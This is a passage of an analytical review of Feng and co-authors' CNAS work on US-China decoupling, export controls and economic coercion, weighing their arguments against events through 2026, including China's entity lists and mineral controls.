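Saha and Feng expected the pandemic to speed up decoupling. However, China is still the world's leading exporter, and the pandemic helped it because its factories recovered faster than those in the United States and Europe. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics and policy, found that Trump's first-term tariffs did not change China's position. Lovely (2021) had already told a congressional commission that China's place in supply chains was proving resilient to both the tariffs and the pandemic.

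Direct trade figures can also exaggerate the separation. SCCEI's *U.S.-China Economic Interdependence Has Shifted, Not Disappeared*, a Stanford University research summary, traced Chinese inputs that reached American producers through other countries. Their value rose from under $5 billion in 2000 to over $30 billion in 2020, with much of the trade passing through Mexico. The data end in 2020, so they do not cover the effects of the much larger tariff fight of 2025.

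This evidence supports Farrell and Newman's claim in *The Folly of Decoupling From China* (2020) that a full break is impossible. It is weaker evidence against Feng's narrower argument about technology. The foreword to Bateman's 2022 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said an earlier prediction of a technological split had come "halfway true".

Feng's account of Chinese self-reliance has held up best. In *China Projects Confidence in the Face of Trump’s Tariff Storm*, Hass describes more than five years of preparation for American pressure and says that Trump's second trade war confirmed Xi Jinping's belief in self-reliance. In *The Next Front in US–China Tech and Trade Competition*, Hurel and Feakin point to Huawei's improving chip production and to R1, an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that unsettled financial markets. But another article in China Leadership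 Monitor warns that self-reliance has provoked a foreign backlash and may bring about the restrictions Beijing fears.

Feng and Laskai were only partly right that American technology restrictions would outlast the trade war. Both governments escalated their restrictions in 2025 and then negotiated to roll them back, according to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). By the end of the year the Trump administration was avoiding new export controls and sanctions, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. Feng and Laskai had tried to distinguish the security measures from trade bargaining, but the measures had become part of it. Late in 2025, however, Congress wrote expanded limits on American investment abroad into law.

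## What did Feng and co-authors advise on economic pressure?

Feng and her co-authors advised Washington to put economic pressure on China only with clear aims, a realistic estimate of the effects and, where possible, help from allies. They also warned that China was building its own tools to put economic pressure on the United States. China has since used those tools, and its controls on minerals are stronger evidence for the warning than its sanctions on individual Americans.

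### The assessment for Congress

CNAS published *Rising to the China Challenge*, its assessment for Congress, in January 2020, though the PDF is dated December 2019. Ely Ratner, then CNAS's director of studies, is listed first among the thirteen lead authors, who include Rasser, Rosenberg and Peter Harrell, an adjunct fellow in Feng's programme. Feng is one of six contributors listed after them. The chapters have no individual bylines, so the assessment doesn't show which proposals were hers.

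Ratner and colleagues made nearly a hundred recommendations. In technology, they wanted federal spending on research and development to rise from about 0.7 per cent of GDP in 2018 to 1.2 per cent, its level in the 1970s. For artificial intelligence, they recommended government work on technical standards, more public data, and more computing power for university researchers, who have less money than companies. They also favoured more visas for skilled workers and closer screening of Chinese applicants for espionage risks.

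One of the most specific proposals from Ratner and colleagues was to broadly restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, in agreement with the other supplier countries. China wanted to produce more of its own chips but needed foreign equipment, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 90 per cent of the market for it. Ratner and colleagues accepted that American companies would lose profits they might have spent on research, and wanted the government to help replace some of that funding. They thought controls on chips themselves "should be rare and targeted". The Biden administration's rules of October 2022 matched their advice on equipment but restricted chips much more than they had recommended.

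They also warned about rare earths, metals used in electronics, missile guidance and fighter aircraft. China supplied 80 per cent of American rare earth imports in 2018 and had at least 85 per cent of the world's processing capacity. Ratner and colleagues recommended more mining and processing outside China, recycling, and research into substitutes.

Feng and co-authors thought Washington should stop trying to force fundamental changes in China's state-led economy. But they opposed a broad decoupling because it would be needlessly expensive and give up the leverage that trade provides. They preferred new trade agreements with Asian and European partners, and they wanted any further tariffs on China to avoid basic consumer goods. They also recommended requiring Chinese companies to leave American stock exchanges if they did not meet American audit rules within three years.

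Ratner and colleagues also found that the government relied heavily on tariffs, sanctions and investment controls without much rigorous study of whether they worked. They asked for research, practice exercises and a set of guiding principles. Three months later, Feng and two of the lead authors published a report on the same problem.

### What counts as economic pressure

Harrell, Rosenberg and Feng wrote CNAS's *A New Arsenal for Competition* (2020), published on 24 April. Feng's part in it was much clearer than in the assessment for Congress, because the report had only three authors. Harrell and Rosenberg had both served in the Obama administration. All three spoke at the online launch with Damien Ma of the Paulson Institute, according to CNAS's *Virtual Report Launch* (2020).

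They defined coercive economic measures as restrictions on trade, investment and financial flows meant to impose costs on a target, in order to advance a strategic objective or win a policy concession from a government, group or individual. The definition excludes aid, development projects and favourable trade deals. Rosenberg and Harrell had already used it in CNAS's *China's Use of Coercive Economic Measures* (2018), which they wrote with Edoardo Saravalle.

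The two purposes need different tests of success. For example, an export control might keep a component away from the Chinese military without persuading Beijing to change any policy.

The most prominent US measures were tariffs on about two-thirds of imports from China. The interim trade deal of January 2020 left most of these tariffs in place. The United States also used export controls, import restrictions, investment reviews, sanctions and prosecutions for intellectual property theft. Harrell, Rosenberg and Feng expected these other tools to matter for years, whatever happened in the trade talks.

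China had traditionally relied on informal measures that it could deny. Officials delayed paperwork, refused visas, carried out surprise inspections or invented problems with the quality of imported goods. China restricted trade with Canada after Canadian authorities detained Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in 2018. It did the same to Australia the next year as tensions rose over several issues, including Australia's ban on Huawei in its 5G networks. It had been more restrained towards the United States, mostly answering tariffs with tariffs. But it was preparing more formal tools, including a list of "unreliable" foreign companies.

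### Why the results were mixed

Harrell, Rosenberg and Feng judged that American economic pressure on China had produced mixed results. Tariffs had put some pressure on China's economy and given Washington leverage for the interim deal, but had not won fundamental concessions. Chinese exports to the United States fell by about 20 per cent, yet China's total exports in 2019 were flat because sales to other countries grew. Huawei reported higher revenue in 2019 despite American export restrictions, thanks to strong growth within China.

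These figures are weaker evidence of failure than they look. Flat exports may still be a loss if they would otherwise have grown. The Huawei claim rests on a newspaper article from October 2019, only five months after the company went on the Entity List. Washington also tightened the restrictions in May 2020, after the report came out, to cover chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology.

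The authors attribute the limited results partly to China's size. China is the largest trading partner of dozens of countries, so it can redirect trade when the United States acts alone. Smaller targets such as Iran and Venezuela were far less able to do this.

They also blamed confusion in Washington. A target has little reason to give way if it cannot tell what would end the pressure. The legal notice on Huawei cited alleged violations of sanctions on Iran, other public statements pointed to China's 5G ambitions, and Trump suggested that a trade deal could resolve the matter. The administration also sometimes seemed divided over whether to use tariffs to win concessions or to separate the two economies.

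American officials had, at best, a rough understanding of how to model what each measure could achieve. Both governments valued some ambiguity because it gave them flexibility and let them deny their intentions. Harrell, Rosenberg and Feng thought this ambiguity also discouraged investment and made accidental escalation more likely.

They advised Washington to be clearer about its objectives and signal them to Beijing and allies. They also advised it to study the effects of its measures and its own exposure to Chinese pressure, and to strengthen the departments that do this work. They wanted closer cooperation with allies and American companies, and more investment at home. They argued that the United States could not isolate China from the world economy, so it should concentrate on areas that mattered to national security and where it had lasting leverage.

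Help from allies may be hard to get. CNAS (2021) found that other countries might be more reluctant than the United States to act against China, for fear of the economic and political consequences. It suggested that persuasion might serve Washington better than coercion. The programme was still working on the lack of a strategy in April 2026, when its director, Emily Kilcrease (2026), proposed an American doctrine of economic pressure in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*.

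### AI companies and China's response to export controls

A clear aim does not guarantee a result. Harrell, Rosenberg and Feng's example of a well-defined measure was a set of export restrictions on Chinese AI and surveillance companies. Washington suspected them of involvement in the detention of about a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region. The Commerce Department listed 28 organisations in October 2019, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is another Washington think tank.)

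Feng returned to these restrictions in August 2020 in a short CNAS article she wrote alone, *China's View of the United States' Expanded Use of Export Controls*. She reported that China had responded with a propaganda campaign to counter accounts of Uyghur oppression. She concluded that the wider use of export controls had been ineffective at protecting the American lead in technology and at changing China's behaviour.

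After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List, China's commerce ministry announced an Unreliable Entity List, and state media threatened to put FedEx on it. Feng saw the Chinese list as an imitation of the American one. CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* later also described China building tools that mirror American ones. Feng repeated her earlier argument that American controls would make China more self-sufficient, citing Huawei's switch from the American suppliers Qorvo and Broadcom to its own subsidiary, HiSilicon.

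Feng's evidence is stronger on efforts to become self-sufficient than on technological progress. A country can work hard at self-sufficiency and still fall further behind. HiSilicon, for instance, designed chips but relied on manufacturers that used American technology.

Feng's former co-author Harrell (2024) later took a more favourable view of export controls, telling a congressional commission on China that the October 2022 chip controls had "the hallmarks of a successful export control strategy". They had a clear objective, to slow China's progress in chips and AI. They also covered the whole country, whereas controls on individual companies had become harder to enforce because goods could reach those companies through others. His view is compatible with the 2020 report, because slowing a rival's technology does not require the rival to concede anything.

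Steinfeld (2025) takes a position closer to Feng's, arguing that the controls hinder American chip companies where they are strongest and give Chinese companies more reason to develop technology that the United States may be unable to control.

Feng writes about AI mainly as an American advantage to protect or as a means of surveillance. None of her main publications discusses AI safety, in the sense of preventing accidents or a loss of human control, and CNAS's list of her recent work includes no title about AI. The closest passage is a recommendation in the assessment for Congress that Washington develop norms for AI and biotechnology with allies and discuss them with Beijing.

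### The sanctions on Trump's former officials

On 20 January 2021, as Joe Biden became president, China imposed sanctions on people it blamed for Trump's China policy. Eight days later, Feng and Edward Fishman, a former State Department official, drew lessons from the sanctions in *Beijing’s Warning Shot to Biden*, published in Defense One.

They counted ten targets, including former secretary of state Mike Pompeo, while other reports, such as Barrett's *China sanctions 28 Trump associates minutes after Biden’s inauguration* (2021), counted 28. Both numbers come from the announcement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Pompeo and Others* (2021), which refers to 28 people but names only ten. The China Project's *Beijing places sanctions on Trump administration officials* (2021) noted that it was unclear when the other names would come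 out.

China barred the ten and their immediate families from entering the mainland, Hong Kong or Macao. It also "restricted" business with companies and institutions associated with them. Fishman and Feng called this a prohibition, which is stronger than the ministry's wording. They thought American companies would have to choose between hiring such people and keeping access to the Chinese market. DW's *China sanctions Pompeo, officials over Xinjiang statements* (2021) reported that a spokeswoman for Biden's National Security Council called the sanctions "unproductive and cynical".

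Fishman and Feng saw the sanctions as part of a larger change in Chinese law. The year before, China had passed an Export Control Law under which it claimed authority over companies and individuals anywhere in the world if they endangered its national security. It had also updated its catalogue of technologies subject to export limits and formally created the Unreliable Entity List.

On 9 January 2021, China's commerce ministry added blocking rules, which let it forbid companies to comply with foreign restrictions on dealing with Chinese firms. Fishman and Feng saw these rules as a response to American secondary sanctions, which press companies in third countries to stop doing business with a target. A multinational bank, for example, could face punishment from either China or the United States for obeying the other.

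Fishman and Feng argued that American officials had long treated sanctions as almost free of cost and could no longer do so. Russia had answered Western sanctions in 2014 by banning Western food, but European farmers found other buyers and Russian consumers suffered more. China could do greater damage. Its restrictions on Australian goods cost Australia an estimated $3 billion in 2020. After a National Basketball Association team manager supported protesters in Hong Kong, Chinese state television stopped showing the league's games and Chinese companies cut ties, which cost the league hundreds of millions of dollars.

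Fishman and Feng still wanted a tough policy towards Beijing, but with fewer sanctions, almost none of them unilateral. They proposed more intelligence work on other countries' sanctions policies and a search for weak points in the American economy. They also wanted the government to organise companies into a network that would share concerns and respond together to Chinese threats. Such a network would be hard to sustain, because a company that stayed out could take the business its rivals lost in China. Fishman and Feng did not explain how the government would prevent that.

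### China's tools in 2025 and 2026

Fishman and Feng acknowledged that many Chinese sanctions had been largely symbolic. China had threatened American companies that sold arms to Taiwan, but most of them did little business in China, and Beijing did not follow through. When China imposed sanctions on US senators in 2020, the only clear result was visa restrictions.

CSIS's *Deny, Deflect, Deter* reached the similarly sceptical conclusion that Chinese economic coercion "simply is not very effective". It examined eight cases since 2010, including those against Japan, South Korea, Australia and Lithuania. However, most of those cases began before China had the new laws, and none involved the United States.

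China used the new tools directly against American organisations in 2025. On 4 April it put 11 of them on the Unreliable Entity List, which barred them from trade with China and new investment there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). That month it also banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American entities. It later suspended both measures, and in November 2026 it extended the suspensions for two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported the extension for the export ban. Such short extensions leave the companies with little certainty, but the measures harm them much less while suspended than they would in force.

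Minerals gave China more leverage than these lists did. In 2024, China banned, in principle, exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium and antimony. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

In October 2025, China also gave its rare earth controls some reach beyond its borders and extended them through a "50 per cent rule" on ownership. Ten days earlier, the United States had adopted its own ownership rule, extending its export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Many in Washington saw China's move as a disproportionate escalation. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* reported that Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, called it a reciprocal response.

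Washington later suspended its ownership rule under the truce and extended the suspension in November 2026, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. This is good evidence for Fishman and Feng's claim that American restrictions now have consequences for the United States. It does not show how much the minerals contributed to the suspension, because the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs and port fees.

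Fishman and Feng mentioned supply chains only in general terms, while the assessment for Congress had identified the dependence on Chinese rare earths a year earlier. The network of companies they proposed would have done little to reduce that dependence, since companies that take a common position still need the minerals. Their advice to look for weak points in advance was more useful.

China may also have aims beyond retaliation. Medeiros and Polk (2025) argue that China appears to be using export controls to keep other countries dependent on certain Chinese technologies and to encourage innovation at home. China Kennisnetwerk (2026) describes how China has gone from being mainly a target of export controls to using them increasingly assertively. According to Index.vn's *China steps up export controls amid growing use of policy tools*, the European Chamber of Commerce in China has counted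 20 such uses of economic power since 2020, half of them involving bottlenecks in global supply chains.

The same article reports that Beijing published rules in 2026 that let it punish foreign companies for assessing their Chinese suppliers in depth and bar people who break the rules from leaving China. The rules may make it riskier for companies to gather the information about US vulnerabilities that Feng and her co-authors wanted Washington to have.
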